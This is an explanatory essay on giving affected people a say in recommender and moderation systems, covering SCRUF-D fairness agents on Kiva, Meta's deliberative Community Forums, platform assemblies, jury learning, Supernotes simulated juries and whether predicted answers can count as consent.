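An agent for health loans might compare those loans' share of recent recommendations with their share of all available loans. An agent for Africa might require at least one African loan in every list. Another agent could promote loans above $5,000, which Kiva's lenders are less likely to support because each contribution makes a smaller difference.

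In the journal version, Aird and colleagues (2024) work through an example with six loans. The first lender has previously supported small loans in Central America and the Middle East. The system picks the health agent by lottery, then weights the recommender's scores at 75% and the agent's at 25%.

| Loan | Recommender | Health agent | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: clothing, Middle East | 0.6 | 0 | 0.45 |
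| B: clothing, Central America | 0.5 | 0 | 0.375 |
| C: health, Central America | 0.3 | 1 | 0.475 |
| D: clothing, Middle East | 0.3 | 0 | 0.225 |
| E: agriculture, Africa | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| F: health, Africa | 0 | 1 | 0.25 |

The lender sees C, A and B, which meets the health agent's target but includes no African loans. For a second lender with similar tastes, the system picks the Africa agent, and the list becomes A, B and E after a random tie-break between E and F. By the third lender, all the agents have met their targets, so the system shows the recommender's own list unchanged. Each lender's list therefore depends partly on who visited before them.

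### Choosing an agent for each lender

Aird, All and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Social Choice Mechanisms for Recommendation Fairness in SCRUF*, tested the system on records of 4,005 Kiva lenders and 110,371 ratings or loans. One agent promoted loans of a protected size, which made up about 4% of the total. The other promoted loans to the 16 countries with the lowest funding rates. The researchers set targets of 30% and 20% of recommendations and calculated fairness over the previous 100 lenders:

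fairness = share of recommendations ÷ target share, up to a maximum of 1

Compatibility depended on how varied a lender's past choices were. A lender who had funded loans both inside and outside the protected group counted as more open to the agent's suggestions than one who had funded only one kind.

They compared three ways of choosing agents. Suppose 12% of recent recommendations are loans of the protected size and 16% are loans to the 16 countries, and a lender's compatibility is 0.5 with the size agent and 0.9 with the country agent.

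| | Size agent | Country agent |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 0.12 ÷ 0.30 = 0.4 | 0.16 ÷ 0.20 = 0.8 |
| Unfairness × compatibility² | 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.150 | 0.2 × 0.81 = 0.162 |
| Least Fair | Chosen | Not chosen |
| Lottery | 48% chance | 52% chance |
| Weighted | 48% of the agents' weight | 52% of the agents' weight |

Least Fair always picks the agent furthest from its target, even if the lender has no interest in its loans. An agent whose target is hard to reach can block the others for a long time. The lottery avoids this by giving every agent below its target a chance of being picked, provided the lender is at all compatible with it. Weighted allocation uses all such agents at once.

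### Comparing the voting rules

A voting rule then combines the chosen agents' rankings with the recommender's, and Aird and colleagues tried four such rules. Rescoring adds a bonus to the scores of protected loans, and Borda uses only the loans' ranks. Copeland compares the loans in pairs and counts how many others each one beats. Ranked Pairs uses the same comparisons, starting with the largest margins and skipping any result that would create a cycle.

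The six loans above show how the rules differ. The table gives the top three loans under each rule when the health agent has 25% or 55% of the weight.

| Rule | Agent has 25% | Agent has 55% |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of scores | C, A, B | C, F, A |
| Borda | A, B, C | C, A, F |
| Copeland or Ranked Pairs | A, B, C | C, F, A |

Under the pairwise rules, an agent with less than half the weight only breaks the recommender's ties. With more than half, it decides every comparison in which it has a preference, so loan F, which the recommender scored at zero, rises from fifth place to second. Under Borda, the ranking changes more gradually as the agent's weight increases.

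The Kiva results show a similar pattern. Aird and colleagues measured accuracy by how well the top ten recommendations matched lenders' actual choices. Rescoring was the most accurate and least fair rule, followed by Borda, Ranked Pairs and Copeland, each less accurate and fairer than the one before. Rescoring with a lottery was both more accurate and fairer than Borda, so Borda's advantage with predicted votes doesn't make it the best choice here.

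The main exception was Weighted allocation, under which the pairwise rules had little effect. Suppose the recommender has 40% of the weight and the agents share 60%. A single agent with 60% would win every comparison in which it had a preference. If two agents have 30% each and only one prefers a particular loan, the recommender outvotes it 40 to 30. Dividing the same weight among more concerns can therefore leave each one unable to outvote the recommender alone, which matters because the researchers expect Kiva to need between five and ten agents.

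On Kiva, the same lenders tended to be compatible with both agents. To test users whose compatibility differed more sharply, Aird and colleagues created artificial users who arrived in three groups. The first was open to one agent's items, the second to the other's, and the third to neither. With Ranked Pairs, Least Fair allocation kept selecting the agent that was harder to satisfy, even when the arriving users had little interest in its items. Its results were fairer than those of Weighted allocation but substantially less accurate.

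Aird, Štefancová and colleagues (2024) later combined agents with different definitions of fairness on several data sets. However, *Aggregating User Preferences while Ensuring Equity, Diversity, and Inclusion using Graph Summarization* (2026) left SCRUF-D out of its experiments because the agents and their voting would have needed to be designed and calibrated separately for each of four data sets.

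### Learned preferences and written ones

WeBuildAI's models learn from the people they represent, so they can differ from what the designers expected, as the volunteers' models did. A SCRUF-D agent contains only what a designer writes into it, but this helps when the people affected are hard to reach. A designer can write an agent for borrowers who have never answered a question, although the agent will still depend on what the designer thinks those borrowers want.

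In the Kiva test, each agent gave the same bonus to every loan in its group. The country agent could reach its target even if all its recommended loans went to one of the 16 countries, because its formula did not measure whether borrowers in the other 15 benefited.

A borrower also belongs to several groups at once. The journal version lists a possible concern for countries with low funding rates, and another that would show loans in proportion to their chance of repayment. A borrower with uncertain income in a country with a low funding rate could gain from the first and lose from the second. An agent for that borrower would need information on which effect mattered more, or on whether the borrower would prefer lower interest to a better place in the list.

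The agents try to get loans into recommendation lists, but the lender may not fund them. In these tests, the agents could promote only loans already in the recommender's list of 50 for that lender, so a borrower whose loan wasn't on any of those lists got no help from the agents.

### Who still had no vote

The people who eat the food had no vote in WeBuildAI. Lee and colleagues explain that the charity didn't have clients' contact details, for privacy reasons, and that clients generally knew little about how the food reached them. The researchers relied on staff at recipient organisations to speak for them. One of the eight models in that group came from an employee of an animal shelter, so the recipient organisations' votes did not always represent hungry people.

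Food pantry staff may understand their clients' needs well but have different interests. An employee might prefer deliveries during quiet hours, while a client with a job might need the food to be available in the evening. Clients can have a view on timing without understanding the whole delivery system.

Relying on volunteers also limited who took part. The charity emailed its contacts, and the researchers replied to people in the order they wrote back, while trying to include different kinds of organisation. All but one of the participants were white. Lee and colleagues planned to recruit more people from minority groups, and to include clients in a later version and teach them some of how the service works.

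Even without clients' contact details, pantries could ask them to answer a short set of comparisons when they collect food. Staff would have to make clear that the answers wouldn't affect anyone's access to food. This approach would still leave out people who never come to a pantry, perhaps because it's too far away.

Kiva's borrowers are further from the recommender. The examples of fairness concerns came from extensive interviews with "stakeholders at Kiva.org", who may not have included borrowers. SCRUF-D would work the same way whether or not borrowers had been consulted. The organisations that distribute the loans could ask borrowers for their views, but borrowers may hesitate to criticise an organisation they depend on for a loan. This approach would also leave out people who wanted a loan but never reached the site.

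### Who can authorise a representative

In WeBuildAI, the 15 people who finished the process saw how their two models behaved and chose one to vote for them, which is close to appointing a proxy. The other eight left before that step, but the final algorithm used all 23 models, including eight that nobody had approved in this way. Those eight models held about 20 of the 100 votes at the published weights. Even an approved model can go out of date if the person's views or job change, so participants would need a way to update or withdraw it.

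Employees of recipient organisations could authorise models of themselves, but the organisations' clients had not chosen those employees as representatives. Clients also had no part in deciding that recipient organisations should get 24 votes and staff 46. The participants set those weights after the researchers had decided which groups to invite.

Aird and colleagues assume that a single organisation develops all of SCRUF-D's agents to make recommendations fair, and that the agents are therefore not rivals. This avoids the problem of strategic voting, but it also means that the platform writes the borrowers' votes, decides how much weight they get relative to the lender's, and can remove an agent without asking the people it represents. Kiva has a good reason to consider borrowers' interests because its mission includes financial inclusion, but borrowers haven't given it permission to decide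 what those interests are.

A stronger arrangement would let the people affected choose their own representatives. Revel's thesis on selecting representatives studies proxy democracy, in which people nominate representatives and the nominations determine each one's influence. Pantry clients could nominate one another, and borrowers' cooperatives could choose someone to set an agent's targets. Choosing a representative takes most people far less time than answering 50 comparisons, but someone still has to reach them. For people nobody can reach, a designer's guess may be the only alternative to no vote. The platform should then at least label it as a guess and publish the formula so others can challenge it.

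Asking people is also of little use if their answers have no effect. In the county that includes Pittsburgh, officials held six public meetings about a tool that scores families when someone reports suspected child maltreatment. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026) searched the official documents for what researchers had learned from affected families in 2019, and found no mention of those findings as a design input, whether used or considered and rejected.

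This is easier to check when an algorithm counts the votes. The charity could remove one participant's model, rerun the algorithm on the same donations and see which went to a different organisation. If it collected answers from clients, it could use the same method to show them how many donations their votes had changed.

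## Random panels and simulated juries

A platform can use a sample to represent users who give no feedback. One option is a random panel, a group of people drawn by lot who learn about a question, discuss it and vote. Another is a simulated jury, a set of predictions about how particular people would vote. Panels can include people who would never answer a survey unprompted, but each panel can decide only a few questions. Simulated juries can cover millions of items, though the predictions must be based on answers people have already given.

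### Meta's Community Forums

Facebook once let all users vote on a proposed change to certain policies if more than 7,000 users commented on it. The result was binding only if turnout passed 30%, according to Tech Policy Press' *Imagining a Roadmap to User-Led Governance of Meta*. On a service with a billion users, a binding result would take more than 300 million votes, and very few people voted.

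Panels don't depend on turnout in this way. Meta lists five that it has held since 2022, which it calls Community Forums:

| Date | Countries | Participants | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2022 | Brazil, France, India, Nigeria, US | 257 | Climate misinformation |
| December 2022 | 32 countries | Over 6,300 | Harassment in virtual reality |
| October 2023 | Brazil, Germany, Spain, US | 1,545 | Principles for generative AI |
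| October 2024 | India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa, Turkey | 887 | How AI agents should treat users |
| November 2025 | India, US | 503 | Uses of AI agents |

Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab worked with Meta on the last four, using a method called Deliberative Polling. Participants fill in a questionnaire, study briefing materials and discuss the proposals in groups of eight to ten. They also question experts who disagree with each other, then fill in the questionnaire again.

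*Results of First Global Deliberative Poll® Announced by Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab* describes the largest forum. Fourteen survey companies recruited samples of social media users, who spent a weekend discussing 56 proposals in 23 languages. China was the main country not represented. A control group of similar size answered the same questionnaires without joining the discussions, so researchers could separate the effect of deliberation from other changes in opinion.

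Much of the agenda concerned members-only spaces in virtual reality:

| Proposal | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|
| Give platforms access to video from these spaces | 59% | 71% |
| Make spaces with repeated harassment less visible | 53% | 63% |
| Make their creators take a course in moderation | 67% | 78% |
| Warn users who enter them | 76% | 85% |
| Remove them | 39% | 43% |
| Ban their creators from making more | 38% | 45% |

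The second proposal is close to a ranking decision, and participants preferred it to removal. Opinions shifted less than the percentages suggest. Support for video access rose by 12 percentage points, but the average rating rose only from 6.8 to 7.3 on a scale of 0 to 10.

Panels can also include people who don't use a product and so leave no behavioural data. In the 2023 forum, about 60% of participants had used ChatGPT. Where users and non-users disagreed, the non-users were generally more cautious, and the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2024) found that their views usually moved closer together during the discussions.

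Meta didn't have to follow any of the forums' recommendations. Meta's *Improving People’s Experiences Through Community Forums* (2022) introduced the forums as a new method "for making decisions", but the company now says that they inform its decisions. It credits the virtual reality forum with a direct role in the launch of "mute assist", a tool for public spaces that detects speech automatically. After the climate forum, Meta wouldn't tell a reporter what participants had recommended, according to Platformer's *Facebook's big new experiment in governance*. So outsiders couldn't check whether the company had followed the participants' advice.

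### Letting a panel set the objective

Aviv Ovadya, a researcher on technology and democracy, proposed a stronger version in the Belfer Center's *Towards Platform Democracy*. Platforms would put divisive questions to a "platform assembly", including what their recommendation engines should reward. Ovadya's worked example concerns political advertisements on Facebook in the United States:

1. Facebook gives a fixed sum to an independent organisation to run an assembly on a stated question.
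2. It commits in advance to adopt every recommendation that wins more than, say, 70% of the vote, or to explain in detail why it has rejected any with more than 50%.
3. The organisation invites all American users, and possibly non-users whom the decision affects, then draws about 100 members by lot to match the population.
4. Over several weekends, members hear from experts and interested parties, write or amend proposals, and vote.

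The whole process could take less than three months. Ovadya's later *Bridging-Based Ranking*, published by the Belfer Center, suggests that the affected public should decide what recommender systems reward and argues that bridging should be the default.

In *Democratic AI is Possible*, Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2024) distinguish six levels of power that a company can hand over. Applied to a feed, they would look like this:

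| Level | Who sets the feed's objective |
|---|---|
| 0 | The company alone |
| 1 | The company, after hearing a panel's advice |
| 2 | A panel, unless the company vetoes its decision by a procedure fixed in advance |
| 3 | A panel, with no veto if the decision is feasible |
| 4 | As in level 3, and certain events automatically trigger a new panel |
| 5 | As in level 4, and democratic bodies also decide when and how to use panels |

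They put Meta's forums at level 1. Meta's Oversight Board reaches level 4 for its rulings on individual posts, which are binding, but its members are experts who were not chosen to represent the public. Two of the researchers, Milli and Revel, worked at Meta when the paper came out.

The size of the panel matters more when its vote is binding. Suppose 65% of all users would support a proposal if they went through the same process. A perfectly random panel of 100 would give it more than 70% of the vote about one time in eight. If 75% of users would support it, the panel would give it 70% or less about one time in seven. A panel of 6,300 would rarely be off by more than about one percentage point, but the people in Meta's large forum rated proposals that others had written. A company could have a small assembly draft the options and a large sample vote on them.

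### Invitations, agendas and cost

Panels depend on people accepting an invitation. *From Clicks to Consensus* (Kyi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure for citizens' assemblies. Organisers invite about 10,000 to 30,000 people at random, then fill 30 to 200 seats by a lottery among those who volunteer, with quotas for traits such as age, gender and social class.

Quotas correct only for the traits they cover. Suppose half of the people invited distrust the platform, and 2% of them volunteer, compared with 4% of the others. Distrustful people then make up a third of the volunteers. They will also make up about a third of a panel chosen to match the population on age, gender and class, if distrust is unrelated to those traits.

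Kyi and colleagues suggest setting quotas for attitudes as well, by asking about them in the invitation or a census. The organisers would need to know how common each attitude is in the whole population, and a voluntary survey may give the wrong figure for the same reason the panel is unbalanced. A census would work better because nearly everyone has to answer it. Paying people for their time and providing childcare and internet access also help raise the acceptance rate, and Meta provides the last two where people need them.

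Even a balanced panel may have only one or two members from a small group. Kyi and colleagues propose letting vulnerable groups hold their own assemblies on questions that affect them differently. DemocracySpot's *New publication* introduces an article that proposes combining several panels to include people a single panel leaves out.

The choice of agenda is harder to fix. Meta picks the subject of each forum, although Stanford and outside experts help prepare the materials. Kyi and colleagues cite research in which assembly members saw through powerful groups' attempts to frame an issue, but members still can't vote for an option they aren't offered or answer a question the company doesn't ask. None of Meta's five forums was mainly about what the Facebook or Instagram feed should maximise.

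Ovadya proposes that an independent organisation run the assembly, that members write proposals and call their own experts, and that perhaps a body like the Oversight Board choose the subjects. After seeing Meta's process from the inside, Ovadya wrote in WIRED's *Meta Ran a Giant Experiment in Governance* (2023) that participants needed more power and the process should be more public.

Platformer reported that Meta's process had to become cheaper before the company could rely on it. Cost is a weaker objection when panels set objectives than when they judge individual posts, because a platform has few objectives and each one shapes billions of feeds. A panel could decide, for example, that predicted comments must never outweigh predicted satisfaction, and leave the exact weights to engineers.

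Ovadya and colleagues only partly accept another objection, that people should choose their own feeds. They agree that individuals should make most decisions, but not those with large effects on other people. For example, a user who turns off divisive content still lives among people who see it. They also warn against binding a company to the results of a badly run process. Level 2 therefore seems a sensible place to start, with a narrow question about ranking and a veto that the company has to explain in public.

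### Choosing the jury

Platforms also make some decisions far too often to use a panel, such as whether each new comment is abusive. They usually train a classifier on comments that paid annotators have labelled, and it learns the majority's view. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Lam and colleagues, 2022) instead predicts how each annotator would label a new comment, then lets the designer decide which annotators count.

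The dataset contained 107,620 social media comments, each rated by five people on a scale from 0 (not toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic). Each of the 17,280 annotators rated at least 20 comments and answered questions about traits such as gender, race and politics. When the ratings were reduced to toxic or not toxic, with 1 as the dividing line, annotators disagreed with each other 36% of the time.

The method borrows from recommender systems. Its model has separate parts to represent the comment's text, the annotator's groups, and the annotator as an individual. The designer specifies the makeup of a twelve-person jury, such as six women and six men. The system draws 100 juries with this makeup, averages the predicted ratings within each, and takes the median of those averages as the verdict.

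Suppose the model predicts that women would rate a comment's toxicity at 1.5 on average and men at 0.8. A jury of six women and six men gives it 1.15, so it counts as toxic. With three women and nine men, the score falls to 0.98 and the comment no longer counts as toxic. The system can search for the smallest change to the jury that reverses the verdict, which shows the designer how much the verdict depends on who is on the jury. WeBuildAI also built a model of each participant, but its participants helped choose the weights, while here the designer can choose the whole jury alone.

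Gordon and colleagues tested the predictions on comments that the model hadn't seen:

| What the model knows about the annotator | Average error (scale of 0 to 4) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.90 |
| Groups only | 0.81 |
| Groups and the individual's past ratings | 0.61 |

Knowing people's groups produced less than a third of the improvement. A designer who models "women" or "conservatives" as if each group had one opinion will therefore miss most of the differences between individuals. The full model also narrowed the gaps in error between groups. Compared with the standard classifier, it reduced error from 1.12 to 0.65 for Black annotators and from 0.83 to 0.62 for Asian annotators.

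Eighteen online community moderators designed juries for a hypothetical platform, and the researchers could analyse 16 of the juries. The proportion of non-white members in these juries was 2.9 times that in the original pool of annotators. On average, 13.6% of the juries' verdicts differed from those of a standard classifier, and differences were more common on comments that divided the annotators.

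It is unclear how many of those changes came from the new juries, because the comparison also switched from one kind of model to another. Running the jury model with the original mix of annotators would have separated the two effects. The changed verdicts also aren't necessarily better, since a designer could fill a jury with bigots. Gordon and colleagues therefore want organisations to publish the make-up of their juries, so that others can challenge it, and to remain responsible for the verdicts.

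### A simulated jury for Community Notes

De, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *Supernotes*, used a simulated jury to choose which text to show people. On 91% of the posts for which somebody had proposed a community note, no note had gained enough support across viewpoints to appear. The researchers suspected that many of these notes were one-sided or contained only part of the useful information. Their system combines them:

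1. A language model writes 100 candidate notes from those that volunteers have already proposed.
2. The system draws past raters at random and predicts whether each would call a candidate helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful.
3. It combines the predictions with the Community Notes scoring rule.
4. It rejects candidates that are argumentative, too long or contain new links, and picks the highest scorer of the rest.

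The predictions come from a neural network trained on 2.1 million real ratings. The only information it uses about each rater is the leniency and viewpoint scores from the Community Notes model. On posts that weren't in the training data, the simulated jury picked the note that real raters had scored highest 70% of the time, about twice as often as chance. When there were more than three notes to choose from, the figure fell to 49%.

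De and colleagues then asked 42 Americans, half of them left-leaning and half right-leaning, to compare the chosen notes with the best existing ones across 100 posts. Participants didn't know which was which, and preferred the new note 75.2% of the time. In a second test, 20 people compared the jury's choice with a random candidate note written by the same language model, and preferred the jury's choice 61.5% of the time. The jury therefore helped, but much of the improvement probably came from having a language model combine the notes.

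The simulated jury also seems to have overestimated the new notes' scores. De and colleagues tested only posts for which it scored the new note above X's 0.40 threshold. When they calculated scores from the participants' ratings, the new notes averaged 0.32 and the existing ones 0.24. Each note had only about five ratings, and the scoring rule pulls the scores of such notes towards zero, which may explain part of the shortfall. Picking the best of 100 candidates could also explain some of it, because the model has often overestimated the winner's score.

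Such errors do less harm if the jury only chooses a draft and volunteers still rate it before it appears. A note published on its predicted score alone would appear without anyone having agreed to it.

### Language models as respondents

Jury learning and Supernotes both need past ratings from the people they simulate. A general-purpose language model can answer questions based on a written description of a person, so a designer could use it to fill in a survey on behalf of users who have never rated anything. De and colleagues mention earlier work by Fish and others that used such models, without special training, to write statements for a group and to judge them.

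A simulated jury's predictions can be right about individuals and wrong about the group, or the reverse. For example, a model may correctly predict that 60% of a group would answer yes to a question but be unable to distinguish the members who would from those who wouldn't.

| How the model answers for each member | Members it gets right | Share of yes answers |
|---|---|---|
| Always gives the likelier answer | 60% | 100% |
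| Says yes with a probability of 60% | 52% | About 60% |

Assigning each person their most likely answer predicts individuals better but leaves out minority answers. De and colleagues saw a similar effect in their simulated jury. When the system gave every rater their most likely answer, it produced too many "helpful" ratings, and the average error in note scores was 0.16. Drawing each answer according to its predicted probability reduced the error to 0.09.

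Random draws restore the right amount of disagreement only if the probabilities are right, and they don't identify who disagrees. If a model's only information about someone is that he is a conservative man of 60, it has to treat all such men alike, much as the groups-only model did with annotators. More detail about each person would help, but little is available for users who don't give feedback.

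A small human sample can correct the group total. Survey statisticians use a difference estimator:

corrected share = predicted share among everyone + (real share in the sample − predicted share in the sample)

Suppose a platform has 10,000 users and a model predicts that 70% of them would approve of a new objective. The platform asks 200 users chosen at random, and all of them answer. The model predicted that 68% of these 200 would approve, but only 55% do. The corrected estimate is 70 + 55 − 68 = 57%.

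The benefit depends on how often the model is right about individuals. If it was wrong about 40 of the 200 people, the corrected estimate has a margin of error of 5.9 points, compared with 6.9 for the 200 answers alone. The 10,000 predictions then reduce the margin about as much as surveying 70 more people would, so most of the information still comes from the 200 who answered. If the model was wrong about 60 people, with the same overall bias, this formula gives a larger margin than the survey alone.

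### People who never answer

The correction works because the platform can compare predictions with real answers, which it can't do for someone who never answers anything. Jury learning was tested on annotators who had each rated at least 20 comments, and the Supernotes jury was tested on people who had rated notes. High accuracy for these groups is weak evidence of accuracy for people who rate neither comments nor notes.

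Suppose one in five of the 10,000 users would refuse every request, and the 57% figure is exactly right for the rest. Approval among all users could then be anywhere from about 46% to 66%. The model may predict that the refusers resemble everyone else, but this is an assumption that a larger model or another million predictions wouldn't test.

De and colleagues drew jurors from past raters with equal probability, so a person with a few dozen ratings was as likely to be selected as one with thousands. This removes the extra influence of heavy raters. But the Community Notes model places people with few ratings near the centre, so a strongly partisan person who seldom rates may be counted as a moderate. Readers who have never rated a note cannot be selected.

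### Whether a prediction can count as consent

Predicting a person's answer, even perfectly, is not the same as getting their permission. Kyi and colleagues explain that consent under the European Union's data protection law must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. The last condition requires some affirmative action. A person whose answer a model has predicted has taken no such action, may not know about the question, and has had no chance to refuse.

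Kyi and colleagues raise further problems with predicted consent to data collection. The predictions need a lot of personal data, so a company would have to collect a person's data before it could predict whether they would consent to the collection. Users also don't know what the model has inferred about them, so they can't correct it.

These objections matter less when a prediction serves only as evidence for ranking posts, provided the user can see and override it. They matter more when a company reports that "users agreed" to a new objective and most of those users were simulated. The Ash Center's *Democracy as Approximation* (2024) lists whether to allow inference as one of the complex normative questions that democratic ideals raise, and improving the predictions won't resolve it.

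Neither a simulated jury nor a random panel gives each person's consent. A panel's members are strangers to nearly everyone they represent, and those people didn't choose them. Kyi and colleagues propose "consent assemblies", where a random panel would decide for the public whether companies may collect data for a given purpose. They admit that people who care strongly about privacy may be unhappy with the result. But a panel can reject a proposal, negotiate its terms or raise a problem the company hadn't considered. A simulated jury can only estimate how people would answer the question its designer enters, and the people it simulates don't find out about the vote.

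People who have taken part in a panel seem to prefer that systems ask them rather than infer the answer, at least on one related question. In Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*, participants from India and the United States wanted AI agents to adapt to their culture, and preferred that agents ask users about it rather than infer it from their location or language.
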